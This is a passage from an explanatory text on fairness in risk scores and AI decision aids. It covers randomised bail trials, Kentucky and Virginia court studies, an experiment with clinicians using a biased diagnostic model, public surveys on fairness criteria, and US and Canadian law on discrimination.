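Researchers from Harvard and elsewhere made this comparison in Dane County, Wisconsin, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). At a first hearing there, a judicial officer called a commissioner chooses between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the person must deposit before going home. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but they gave the commissioner a printout of the results only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout included the scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation on bail.

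Clerks numbered cases in order of arrival, so the odd- and even-numbered cases should differ only by chance, including in ways nobody recorded. The odd-numbered cases therefore show how commissioners would have decided without the PSA, which an audit like ProPublica's could not show.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. The table gives the share of people who received cash bail:

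| Recommendation | Commissioner did not see it | Commissioner saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

Commissioners' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when they did not see it and in 24% when they did. When they saw the recommendation and departed from it, they were usually more lenient. The share of people with cash bail was almost the same without the PSA (25%) as with it (26%), because the two changes cancelled out.

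The full trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which show the same modest shift towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the PSA and 58% when the commissioner did not. But the PSA had no detectable effect on new crime (28% with it and 27% without), missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

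Danser and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and cash bail seemed to change people's conduct very little. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not with cash bail. If the recommendations change roughly six decisions in 100, and bail affects the conduct of five people in 100, the recommendations would alter the outcome in about three cases in 1,000, too few for a trial of this size to detect. The 5% estimate also matters for fairness, because if it is right, most people who have to pay cash bail bear a burden that does nothing for public safety.

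### Results by race and sex

The county had become interested in risk scores partly because of concern about racial disparities. Imai and colleagues' interim counts show how many people in each group received cash bail:

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 92 of 381 (24%) | 100 of 376 (27%) |
| Non-white men | 105 of 366 (29%) | 110 of 368 (30%) |
| White women | 24 of 115 (21%) | 27 of 131 (21%) |
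| Non-white women | 17 of 81 (21%) | 6 of 73 (8%) |

The racial gap among men barely changed. The gap between men and women grew from about 5 percentage points to 12, even though the PSA's formula uses neither sex nor race. But most of the fall among women comes from 11 fewer non-white women with cash bail. With so few women in the data, the gap could easily have grown this much by chance.

These raw rates do not take account of how people would have behaved. Imai and colleagues therefore used a criterion called *principal fairness*, which compares people who would respond to bail in the same way:

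P(D = 1 | Y(1), Y(0), G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y(1), Y(0), G = B)

Here D = 1 means cash bail, Y(1) is whether the person would commit a crime with cash bail, and Y(0) is whether they would with a signature bond. "Safe" people would commit no crime either way, "preventable" cases would commit one only with a signature bond, and "risky" cases would commit one either way. For safe people, the criterion amounts to equal false positive rates. For the others, it considers preventable and risky cases separately, whereas a false negative rate combines them.

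By this measure, commissioners were already more likely to impose cash bail on men than on women of the same type, and the PSA appeared to widen the difference. The evidence was strongest for violent crime. The PSA had no significant effect on the difference between white and non-white men, which agrees with the final report's finding on race. Any existing racial disparity therefore stayed about the same, so this result does not show that decisions were fair.

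The results for sex are less secure. Nobody can observe how one person would behave under two different decisions, so the researchers estimated each person's type from court records. They assumed that the records contained everything relevant, but commissioners also read a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family. When the researchers allowed for some relevant information missing from the records, the estimates for women became very uncertain.

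### Counting errors when outcomes are missing

Even in a randomised trial, nobody knows whether a person with cash bail would have committed a crime on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to compare errors with and without the PSA despite this gap. Call people harmless if they would commit no crime on a signature bond. Then

harmless people given a signature bond + harmless people given cash bail = all harmless people

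Random assignment makes harmless people about the same share of cases with and without the PSA. Researchers can identify the harmless people who received a signature bond, because they committed no recorded crime. If this group makes up a larger share of cases with the PSA, the share made up of harmless people with cash bail must be smaller by the same amount.

In Imai and colleagues' counts, 53.1% of people with the PSA and 52.4% of people without it received a signature bond and committed no new crime, so needless cash bail was about 0.7 percentage points less common with the PSA. The share of people who received a signature bond and did commit a crime was also lower, at 21.3% with the PSA and 22.4% without it. Combined, the two kinds of error fell by less than two points, which is well within the range of chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement overall, or for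 men, women, white people or non-white people separately.

They also asked what would have happened if the recommendation had replaced the commissioner. No cases in the trial worked this way, so they could calculate only a range of possible results. Even so, the recommendation alone would clearly have led to more needless cash bail, including for non-white people. They found a similar result with Llama 3, a language model from 2024 that is much weaker than current ones.

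Whether this makes commissioners better than the PSA depends on how bad each error is. The data favour commissioners if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a crime by someone on a signature bond. Many people would consider the crime worse, and in the estimates Chouldechova cites, a missed crime is at least 2.6 times as bad as a false positive. At those weights, the trial cannot show whether commissioners or the PSA are better.

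The trial also covered only Dane County, where commissioners were free to ignore the PSA and already gave most people a signature bond. Effects could be larger in a court that detains more people or a county where the PSA predicts better. The same commissioners also handled cases both with and without the PSA printouts. If they learned from the printouts which facts mattered and applied that knowledge to the other cases, the trial would understate the PSA's effect. Imai and colleagues looked for influence between cases and found evidence against it.

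### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* explains that Kentucky had used risk scores since 1976. After a change in the law in June 2011, judges also received a recommendation not to set money bail for lower-risk defendants. The economist Alex Albright used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score.

The method compares how decisions changed after June 2011 for defendants below and above the cut-off. For example, if the share of decisions without money bail rose by 15 percentage points below the cut-off and 5 above it, the estimated effect would be 10 percentage points. This method is weaker than random assignment because it relies on the assumption that the two sets of cases would otherwise have followed the same trend.

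Albright tested two explanations of how recommendations influence judges. Recommendations might only tell judges more about a defendant's risk, in which case adding one to an existing score should change nothing. They might also protect judges from blame, since a judge who followed a recommendation can point to it if the defendant commits a crime. Lenient decisions rose for lower-risk cases, as the second explanation predicts. The fairness of the system therefore depends on where officials put the cut-off and what they recommend on each side of it, as well as on the score.

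Studies of racial disparities in Kentucky's bail system reach different conclusions partly because they measure different things. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that the 2011 law changed bail decisions but raised pretrial release only slightly, and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. After accounting for different trends across regions, she found no effect on racial disparities in detention. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) examined the initial bail decision instead, and found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

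Both findings can be true, because a defendant without a lenient bond may still pay and go home. The statewide racial gap will grow if judges in mostly white counties follow a new recommendation more often than judges elsewhere, even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

*Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a law journal post that draws on both papers, blames the disparities on the risk assessment tools and suggests that Kentucky might need to rework its algorithm. But a new formula would not solve the problem Albright identified in 2019, which was that judges responded differently to people with the same score. *Examining Judicial Pretrial Release Decisions* also found that race mattered alongside the score, among 25,617 defendants in Jefferson County between 2014 and 2017. Being Black was correlated with judges' decisions in the same direction as a felony charge or a high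 risk score, though differences that the researchers did not measure could explain part of the correlation.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's sentencing risk score was meant to reduce the number of low-risk offenders sent to prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges responded to the score but systematically departed from its recommendations. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers reported that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores received shorter ones. These changes largely offset each other, as they did in Dane County. The researchers detected no fall in imprisonment and no gain in public safety, and judges seemed to rely on the score less over time.

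Age explains much of the departure. The Washington Informer reports that the formula added 13 points for a defendant under 30, but only 9 for an older person who had been in prison at least five times. The points for youth improve the prediction because young people reoffend more often. But judges have traditionally been lenient with young defendants, whom they consider less to blame, and they continued to be. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence despite a high score may agree with the prediction and still think a long sentence unfair, so overrides are not always mistakes. Forcing judges to follow the score would have meant harsher treatment for young defendants.

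In a lecture summarized by the Harvard Data Science Initiative (HDSI, 2021), Stevenson reported racial disparities both in the score and in how judges applied it. According to the Informer, after Virginia adopted the score, Black defendants were four percentage points more likely than white defendants to be incarcerated, and their sentences were 17% longer. Those figures alone do not show how much the score contributed, since a gap may have existed before its adoption. If judges apply the same score differently by race, correcting the formula would remove only part of the disparity.

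The Virginia and Dane County results fit the wider research. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of studies of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. It also finds large gaps in what researchers know about how responses vary between judges.

### Clinicians with biased advice

Commissioners in Dane County often ignored the recommendations they were given. If doctors did the same with bad advice, a biased model might do little harm. In a 2023 experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether they would. According to Physician's Weekly, clinicians read nine written cases of patients in hospital with sudden breathing failure. For each case, they estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without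 AI, to measure their normal accuracy. For others, they saw predictions from either a standard model or one the researchers had deliberately biased.

Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations and fell by 11.3 points when they saw the biased model's predictions, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Explaining the biased predictions did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy, even though some of the explanations, which were images marking what the model had used, made the error visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that focused on low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to why a person cannot breathe.

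Explanations may add little even when a model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when they also had explanations, but the extra gain was too small to distinguish from chance. A hospital therefore cannot assume that doctors who see a model's explanations will catch its unfair errors.

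Average accuracy can also hide harm to one group. Suppose that for patients under 80, a model helps clinicians as much as the standard model did, but for older patients, who make up a fifth of the total, it misleads them as much as the biased model did. Clinicians' accuracy would rise by 4.4 points for younger patients and fall by 11.3 points for older ones. Average accuracy would still rise by about 1.3 points, so the model would look successful in a trial that reported only the average. Researchers have to report results by patient group to detect this, and they need enough patients in each group to do it reliably.

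Written cases make such experiments practical because researchers know the correct diagnosis and can give misleading advice without hurting anyone. However, written cases cannot reproduce a hospital ward, where a doctor can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, but may also be tired and short of time. The biased models were also unusually crude. A real model's bias might be weaker and therefore less harmful, or it might be harder to notice.

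In ordinary care, too, doctors may correct little of a score's bias. At the hospital where Obermeyer and colleagues audited the cost score, doctors' reviews left most of the bias in place, although the doctors knew things about their patients that the score did not include.

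## Surveys of what people consider fair

Researchers use surveys, mostly of members of the public recruited online, to study which differences between groups people consider unfair. Trials with judges and clinicians can show how people use a score, but not which differences they consider unfair.

### Adaptive questions about crime and skin cancer

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, looked for the fairness criterion that best matched ordinary people's judgements. They used Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to recruit 100 people for a case about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each question showed ten invented people with their race, sex and actual outcome, along with the predictions of two algorithms that were equally accurate overall. Participants chose the algorithm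 they considered more discriminatory and explained why.

A survey answer can reveal which definition of fairness a respondent favors. In an invented example, three of five Black defendants and one of five white defendants reoffend. Algorithm 1 flags all four reoffenders and one Black defendant who does not reoffend. Algorithm 2 flags the white reoffender and two of the three Black reoffenders. Each algorithm makes one mistake. Algorithm 1 has the larger gap in selection rates, because it flags 80% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants, while algorithm 2 flags 40% and 20%. Algorithm 2 has the larger gap in false negative rates, because it misses 33% of Black reoffenders and no white ones, while algorithm 1 misses no reoffenders. A respondent who calls algorithm 1 more discriminatory probably cares more about selection rates.

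The software began by treating four criteria as equally likely. After each answer it updated their probabilities, allowing for some inconsistency, and picked the next question to separate them as well as possible. In simulations, random questions took at least 600 answers to identify a person's criterion, but chosen questions took only about 20, the most that any participant answered. The table shows the share of people whom the software matched to each criterion with more than 80% confidence:

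| Criterion | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | 80% | 73% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Predictive parity | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| No confident match | 14% | 24% |

The researchers had expected most people to favour equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for medicine. Participants favoured equal selection rates instead, possibly because this is the only one of the four definitions that people can check without comparing predictions with outcomes. One participant, for example, wrote "It expected only black females to reoffend" without mentioning who actually reoffended.

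To make the other criteria easier to use, the researchers calculated the disparities for another 20 participants in each case. Equal selection rates still matched 17 of 20 in the crime case but only 9 of 20 in the skin cancer case, so the finding is less secure for medicine. Another version, with 50 participants per case, replaced equal selection rates with two other criteria. About half of the participants matched none of the criteria. The most common matches were equal false positive rates for crime (32%) and equal accuracy for skin cancer (28%), close to what the researchers had first expected.

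### Choosing between imperfect bail models

Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, got a different result by showing people bar charts of each group's rates. They asked 502 Mechanical Turk workers to choose between two models for granting bail, each of which treated Black and white defendants equally on one measure and unequally on another. In one pairing, the first model had a false positive rate (the rate of wrongly denying bail) of 35% for both races but was 79% accurate for one and 53% for the other. The second was 61% accurate for both races but had false positive rates of 45% and 24%.

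In this comparison, more than half of the participants preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy. The split was 53.7% to 14.6% when the unequal false positive rates disadvantaged white defendants and 56.8% to 18.2% when they disadvantaged Black defendants, with the rest unsure. Unequal false positive rates were also ProPublica's main complaint about COMPAS.

People also preferred equal false positive rates to equal selection rates, by 47.4% to 15.8%, when white defendants were at a disadvantage, but had no clear preference when Black defendants were. In nine of the study's twelve versions, neither model had a clear lead, and at least 24.4% of people favoured each one.

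The wording of the charts in Harrison and colleagues' study may explain some of the preference for equal false positive rates. Dasch, Rice and colleagues, in *Opportunities for a More Interdisciplinary Approach to Perceptions of Fairness*, point out that the charts labelled one measure "Accuracy" and the other "Mistakenly Denied Bail". People tend to give more weight to losses than to equal gains, and a wrongful denial of bail is easier to imagine than a percentage of correct predictions. In an older experiment they cite, people chose surgery for lung cancer more often when they read its survival rate than when they read its death rate. The study's design cannot separate a real preference from this effect. Dasch and colleagues also object that Harrison and colleagues did not correct for running many statistical tests, but the original paper does report a correction.

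Some participants may also have chosen the model with equal false positive rates because it looked more accurate overall. The simple average of its two accuracy figures, 79% and 53%, is 66%, while the other model was 61% accurate for everyone.

The word "discriminatory" in Srivastava and colleagues' question could also have affected their result, because it directs attention to differences between groups. In the bail survey, 39% of people rated at least one model as not very fair even though they saw little or no bias in it. One participant thought that a model that wrongly denied bail to 35% of each race was unbiased but still had a high error rate.

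In eight of the twelve versions, between 58.3% and 80.5% of people preferred a human judge to either model, most often because a judge can consider each case individually. Even among people who saw no bias in either model, about half preferred the judge. A survey that offers only a choice between algorithms would not detect this preference.

### How much accuracy people would give up

Srivastava and colleagues used a separate survey to test how people weigh accuracy against equality. Participants chose among three algorithms:

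| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Middle | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Equal | 86% | 86% | 86% |

People gave more weight to accuracy when an error could shorten a patient's life than when it concerned flu symptoms. They also gave it more weight when the prediction affected prison time than when it affected a $2,000 bail payment. But the equal algorithm is worse for women than either of the others, so a person could reject it out of concern for women. The survey therefore provides little evidence about cases in which equality would help the worse-served group.

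*Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,975 adults whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly matched the US population. Each person made 12 choices between two algorithms for decisions about loans, insurance and healthcare. One algorithm ignored characteristics such as race and sex and was more accurate overall, but it misclassified one group more often. The other removed this gap but was less accurate.

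People chose the equal algorithm 53.5% of the time overall and 51.9% of the time in healthcare. Their choices depended mainly on the size of the loss in accuracy and the size of the gap:

| Share choosing the equal algorithm | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By accuracy lost | 65% | 56% | 39% |
| By the group's extra chance of misclassification | 47% | 53% | 61% |

Support for the equal algorithm rose by three percentage points when the consequences were more severe, whereas Srivastava and colleagues found the opposite effect. The two results may differ because equality protected a disadvantaged group in one survey and made predictions worse for everyone in the other.

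Participants may not have understood the numbers as intended. If an algorithm is wrong about 10% of people, "20% more likely to be misclassified" could mean error rates of about 9% and 11% in two equally large groups, or rates of 0% and 20%. Mourali and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with 594 people about loans, using statements such as "25 of every 100 qualified women are wrongly denied". Support for the equal algorithm fell from 68% to 38% when the loss of accuracy rose from five points to ten, a much steeper drop than in the main survey. Concrete numbers seem to have made people more sensitive to the loss of accuracy, although the follow-up used different people and covered only one kind of decision.

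### Why the groups differ

People may accept a gap in accuracy if they think it has an innocent cause. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, mostly with some technical training, about a cancer prediction system for two groups called Race A and Race B. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three possible combined systems: one 88% accurate for both races, one 83% accurate for both, and one 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

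When the separate models were equally accurate, or the question did not mention them, people preferred equal accuracy. When the separate models differed by ten points, people on average rated the system that kept the difference fairest. Its lead over the system with 88% accuracy for both races was less certain than its lead over the one with 83%. Any lead over the 88% system is surprising, because that system would help Race B without harming Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the separate models as a reference point. Some may also have doubted that a combined system could be that accurate.

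The amount of training data also affected the answers. When the race with better predictions had more data, the three systems' ratings did not differ significantly. When that race had less data, people more clearly favoured keeping the difference. They seem to have been less willing to accept a gap that better data might close.

Two surveys about surgeons' decisions used a less direct method. In *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to rate, from 1 to 7, the fairness of a tool that predicts whether a surgeon will accept a donated kidney for a patient. The 75 participants with usable answers saw ten donors, each with ten possible recipients. The researchers then found the single set of weights on the fairness criteria that best explained everyone's ratings.

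*Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) reports weights of this kind for another predictor. When people judged fairness between races, criteria resembling equal error rates and calibration had weights of 0.44 and 0.42, while equal selection rates had 0.14, almost the reverse of what Srivastava and colleagues found.

Participants in the kidney survey considered the tool fair, and the method explains a favourable rating by giving weight to criteria the tool already meets, so these weights do not show that participants chose those criteria. Both surveys also treated surgeons' decisions as the correct outcome, so if surgeons were biased, a tool that reproduced their bias could score well.

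### Which facts a score may use

Other surveys ask about a score's inputs instead of its results. Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied predictions of reoffending. According to Harrison and colleagues, people judged an input mainly by its relevance, its reliability, and whether the defendant had any choice about it. By these standards, using a defendant's own past convictions is easier to justify than using a relative's.

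Only about a fifth of people thought it fair to use race, but 42% did if race made the predictions more accurate. Many people's preference for leaving race out therefore depends on the consequences, but Nyarko, Goel and Sommers observe in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* that scholars, engineers and policymakers often treat leaving it out as an unconditional ethical requirement. Harrison and colleagues found a similar division over a bail model that used race to achieve equal accuracy. Most people who called the model completely unfair objected to the use of race, while most who called it fair mentioned the equal accuracy.

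People may also overestimate the effect of leaving race out of a model. Participants in the bail survey largely assumed that a model without race as an input was unaffected by race. When such a model produced unequal results, only 6.2% of comments suggested that race, or something related to it, was still influencing the predictions.

### The respondent's own group and politics

In Mourali and colleagues' main survey, the estimated chance of choosing the equal algorithm was 66% for Democrats, 54% for independents and 33% for Republicans. It was 62% for women and 49% for men, and 66% for Black participants and 54% for white participants. Srivastava and colleagues found no such significant differences, but only 19% of their participants were conservative, so they could easily have missed one. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) found that political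 views and personal experience also affected which inputs people considered fair in bail decisions.

In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, one about hiring and one about bail, with 1,193 people in total. In the bail experiment, some participants read about an algorithm that treated similar defendants alike regardless of group. Others read about one more likely to recommend release for members of historically marginalised groups, or one more likely to recommend it for members of historically privileged groups.

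Participants of every race and political leaning approved of equal treatment and rejected favouring the privileged. In the bail experiment, members of racial minorities rated an algorithm that favoured the marginalised as highly as equal treatment, while members of the racial majority rated it as badly as favouring the privileged. Telling participants that past decisions had been unjust did not change their views. Lima and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised.

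Self-interest may also contribute. Tong and colleagues cite research in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when its decisions favoured them. One participant in the bail survey said they chose the model that was more accurate for white people because they were white, but only ten of the 502 participants gave which group was at a disadvantage as the reason for their choice.

### Understanding the criteria

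Dasch and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Saha and colleagues in which 349 people read fairness rules for hiring and answered questions about them. Participants found equal false negative rates and equal opportunity harder to understand than equal selection rates. Participants who understood a rule better tended to like it less. The comprehension test was not very reliable, so this link is uncertain, but some support for a criterion may come from people who have misunderstood it.

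In another study that Dasch and colleagues describe, Yu and colleagues gave people interactive displays of the trade-offs in predicting reoffending. The displays improved understanding but did not increase trust overall. Afterwards, 22.3% of people trusted the predictions more and 25.1% trusted them less.

Discussion can also inform people's choices. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), people without AI expertise learned about fairness measures for loan decisions and negotiated over which to use. Some rejected equal opportunity because it considers only qualified applicants. Others wanted to combine several measures, although the impossibility theorems limit which measures can be satisfied together.

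Patients may need more background before they can take part in such discussions. Rinderknecht, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use*, surveyed 230 patients about AI and their health data, though not about fairness criteria. Of the 199 who answered the relevant question, 76.4% understood how AI can be used in healthcare. A hospital seeking patients' views on false negative rates would have to explain much more than how AI can be used.

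### What a majority can decide

Surveys can help institutions make choices that mathematics can't settle. A hospital considering a fairness constraint has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and Mourali and colleagues' results suggest that many people would accept a loss of five points but not twenty. Surveys can also help institutions anticipate objections. A court that defends a score as calibrated should expect many people to care more about how often the score wrongly flags people in each group.

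A majority can outvote the people who bear most of the harm. Suppose 85% of a county's residents are white and 60% of them support a bail rule, while 90% of the other residents oppose it. The rule still has 52.5% support overall. Participants in these surveys also had nothing at stake, and most were not defendants or patients affected by a score.

Dasch and colleagues stress that what an institution ought to do is a moral question, which findings about people's beliefs do not settle. For example, if people like a rule more when they understand it less, that is no reason to make rules harder to understand. Harrison and colleagues warn developers against settling a trade-off by polling the public, because a choice backed by a bare majority would leave many people unhappy. They recommend that developers disclose the choices built into a model, so that experts and the public can debate them and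 decide whether to use the model at all.

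## What law and regulation require

The law makes some fairness criteria hard to adopt, even before an institution asks the public or its own experts to choose one. Statutes and court rulings rarely mention calibration or error rates, but each legal rule makes one definition of fairness easier to defend than the others.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of their group. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral rule that burdens one group more than others without adequate justification.

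Suppose a court equalises false positive rates by detaining Black defendants with a risk above 35% and white defendants with a risk above 25%. It would then jail a white defendant with a 30% risk but release a Black defendant with the same risk, which is disparate treatment. The US Constitution allows a government to classify people by race only for a compelling purpose and only as far as that purpose requires, and few rules pass this test. Separate thresholds of the kind Hardt and colleagues proposed are therefore very risky for an American court.

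The law on disparate treatment favours leaving race out of a risk score, even when including it would make the score more accurate or better calibrated. Adding race to PATTERN could correct its overstatement of Black men's general risk, but two prisoners whose records differed only in race would then get different scores. The constitutional test for sex is less strict than the test for race, which makes PATTERN's separate scales for men and women easier to defend.

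Designers have more freedom if they use race only to test a formula. They can compare several formulas that ignore race and choose the one with the smallest disparity. Everyone then faces the same formula and threshold. Courts have not settled how far a public body may go in choosing a formula because of its racial results.

A disparate-impact case usually has three steps:

1. The person complaining shows that a neutral rule burdens one group more.
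2. The institution shows that the rule serves a legitimate need.
3. The person complaining can still win by showing that another rule would serve the need with less disparity.

The first step resembles a test of equal selection rates. Federal employment guidelines from 1978, for example, treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. In the earlier two-group table, if everyone flagged is detained, 50% of group A and 75% of group B go free. The ratio of these rates is 0.67, which is below four-fifths, so the score would need a justification. A court could still accept the disparity if the score predicted well and no better alternative existed.

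The result of a disparate impact claim also depends on which people are compared. The cost score that Obermeyer and colleagues audited selected a larger share of Black patients than of white patients, so a lawyer would have to compare equally ill patients to show a disparity against Black patients. Showing that a less discriminatory alternative existed would then be fairly easy, because the researchers had already built a model with a smaller disparity. A disparate treatment claim would probably fail, because the score never used race.

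Disparate impact has a weaker legal foundation than disparate treatment. Since 1976, the US Supreme Court has held that unequal results alone do not violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Liability for unequal results depends on statutes and regulations, which are easier to change than the Constitution.

### Sex as an input in *State v. Loomis*

The best-known US ruling on risk scores in sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). A judge had sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and cited a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, so he could not challenge the score's accuracy, and because the score took his sex into account.

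The court rejected both arguments. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, it reasoned that using sex makes the score more accurate because men reoffend more often on average. It also found too little evidence that the sentencing judge had considered Loomis's sex. In response to the secrecy argument, it noted that the inputs came from public records and Loomis's own answers, which he could check. He could therefore correct a wrong number of past convictions, but this would not show him how much each conviction added to his score.

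The court's reasoning about sex favours calibration within groups over leaving a characteristic out. The Broward County data showed that the same score can overstate women's risk relative to men's. The same accuracy argument could be made for using race. But Loomis did not bring an equal protection claim, so the court did not decide whether accuracy would justify using sex if such a claim were made, and its ruling gives even less support to using race.

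The court barred judges from using COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, but allowed them to consider the scores alongside other evidence when deciding whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge had relied on other factors and said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

According to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016), reports containing a COMPAS score must also carry warnings that some studies question whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minorities as high risk, and that nobody had yet tested it in Wisconsin. These warnings are weak protection, because a judge who reads them does not learn whether a particular defendant's score is too high, or by how much. The court could have required the state to test the score on Wisconsin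 defendants, but did not.

### Accuracy for Indigenous prisoners in *Ewert v. Canada*

Two years later, the Supreme Court of Canada went further in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a long-serving prisoner, is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. He challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending, arguing that no research had established their validity for Indigenous people. The results can affect a prisoner's security level, parole hearings and eligibility for escorted absences, as Matychuk explains in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*.

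Ewert won by seven votes to two. Canadian law requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is accurate, and the majority applied this duty to the tools' results. According to York University's *Ewert v Canada* (2018), the majority found ample reason to doubt that the tools worked across cultures. The Canadian news site rdnewsnow reported that the service had broken the law by ignoring the possibility of systematic disadvantage and doing nothing to check for it. The court did not find a breach of Ewert's constitutional rights.

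The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against the prison service because it had not checked whether its tools were biased, though the court did not find that they were. The missing research put the service in breach of its duty, whereas in Wisconsin missing research led to a warning on the report. The court's *Case in Brief* (2018) states that prison authorities must show that the tools are effective for Indigenous prisoners. The First Step Act similarly requires the US government to check PATTERN for racial neutrality, but the Act does not define the term.

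A natural way to meet the Canadian duty to keep accurate information is to test calibration. Suppose 40% of non-Indigenous prisoners with a "high" rating reoffend, but only 25% of Indigenous prisoners with that rating do. The rating is then misleading for Indigenous prisoners, and the service would have to correct it or stop relying on it. If 40% of prisoners with a high rating reoffended in both groups, the tool would probably pass, even if it rated Indigenous prisoners high risk twice as often and had a higher false positive rate for them. The duty does little to address those disparities. It also does little to address distortions that policing introduces into the records of reoffending, unless the service looks beyond those records.

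### Medical decision tools under Section 1557

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024) applies this ban in detail. Its section 92.210 covers the tools that support clinical decisions and has three parts:

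- Providers must not discriminate through their use of such tools.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use.

The general ban took effect in July 2024. The other two duties followed 300 days later, on 1 May 2025.

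The definition of a tool includes AI models, formulas and paper flowcharts, as well as software that insurers use to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. It excludes tools for billing, scheduling and staffing when they do not affect clinical decisions.

Section 92.210 is closest to the criterion of leaving race out, because the search it requires starts with a tool's inputs. But the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did not ban any input. It called race "highly suspect" and considered age more likely to have a sound clinical purpose, which a provider can show with evidence. For kidney function, it suggested replacing the race-adjusted formula with one that omits race. It also named race-based tools in heart surgery, obstetrics, cancer care and lung testing as possible sources of discrimination.

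Khor et al. and Zink et al. found that including race in cancer models could make predictions better calibrated for Black patients. A hospital could argue that such a model reduces the risk of discrimination, and HHS allows tools that identify and address health disparities as long as their use is not itself discriminatory. HHS's rule gives no statistical test for judging this argument.

HHS does not require providers to search for every tool that uses a proxy for race, because so many facts can indirectly reveal it. The general ban still covers proxy discrimination, and a provider that knows or should know that a tool could discriminate should consult public sources or ask the developer. A hospital would have to identify the cost score because it used age and sex, although the racial disparity came from predicting spending. Without those two inputs, the hospital's search could miss it. But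 a hospital that had read the published audit, which HHS cites, could not easily claim that it didn't know about the disparity.

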